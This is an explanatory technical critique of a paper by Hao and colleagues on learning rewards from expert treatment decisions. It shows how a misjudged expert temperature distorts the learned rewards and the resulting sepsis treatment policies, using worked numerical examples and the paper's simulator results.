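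They set the source temperature to 1 by measuring rewards in units of that temperature. If the experts' true temperature is τ₁, the learned reward is R/τ₁. A policy with target temperature τ₂ then depends on R/(τ₁τ₂), so its temperature in the original units is τ₁τ₂. If τ₁ is 0.5 and the hospital enters 0.2 because it wants a temperature of 0.2 in the original units, the policy's temperature in those units is actually 0.1. In a single choice between two treatments whose original rewards differ by 0.2, the policy picks the better one 88% of the time instead of the intended 73%.

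The error can be worse when the method also uses an anchor with a known reward. Hao and colleagues allow the anchor to be any policy, such as never treating, and suggest that historical outcome data could supply the anchor's average reward in each state. But those data would be in their own units, so the convention τ₁ = 1 is harmless only if someone first divides the values by the experts' true temperature.

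Suppose that in a severe state, withholding treatment has a known reward of −3 and treating has a true reward of −2, and ignore later effects. With τ₁ = 0.5, the log-odds of treatment are 2. An observer who assumes τ₁ = 1 therefore infers a reward of −3 + 2 = −1 for treatment. Being mildly ill and untreated has a known reward of −1.5, so it is better than being severely ill and treated under the true reward but worse under the learned one. In a target where treatment can prevent severe illness, a policy based on the learned reward could let patients deteriorate in order to treat them.

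Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong source temperature could harm both the learned reward and performance in the target. They suggest learning the temperature along with the reward or calibrating it on separate data, but leave both to future work. Their experiments use a sepsis simulator with 128 states and eight actions, and vary the target temperature but not the error in the source temperature.

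The paper's main contribution is a method that solves the source and target equations together. A simpler method first estimates the reward and then treats it as fixed, so any fitting error carries into the target. The joint method removes most of that effect, but it can't correct a wrong temperature. With unlimited data both methods converge to the same answer, so a wrong temperature would cause the same error in both.

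Errors also matter more when the target temperature is low, because small errors in value then change the policy more. For a given error in the values, the proven limit on lost reward is proportional to 1/τ₂. In the experiment with the least source data, the simpler method's loss was 0.171 at τ₂ = 0.05 and 0.055 at τ₂ = 0.4.

At the lower temperature, the joint method cut the mean squared error in the estimated value of each state from 83 to 6.7, but the loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the policies were almost equally good. A hospital that only needed to choose between treatments would do about equally well with either method's values, but one that compared those values with the cost of running the ward could make a very different decision depending on which it used.
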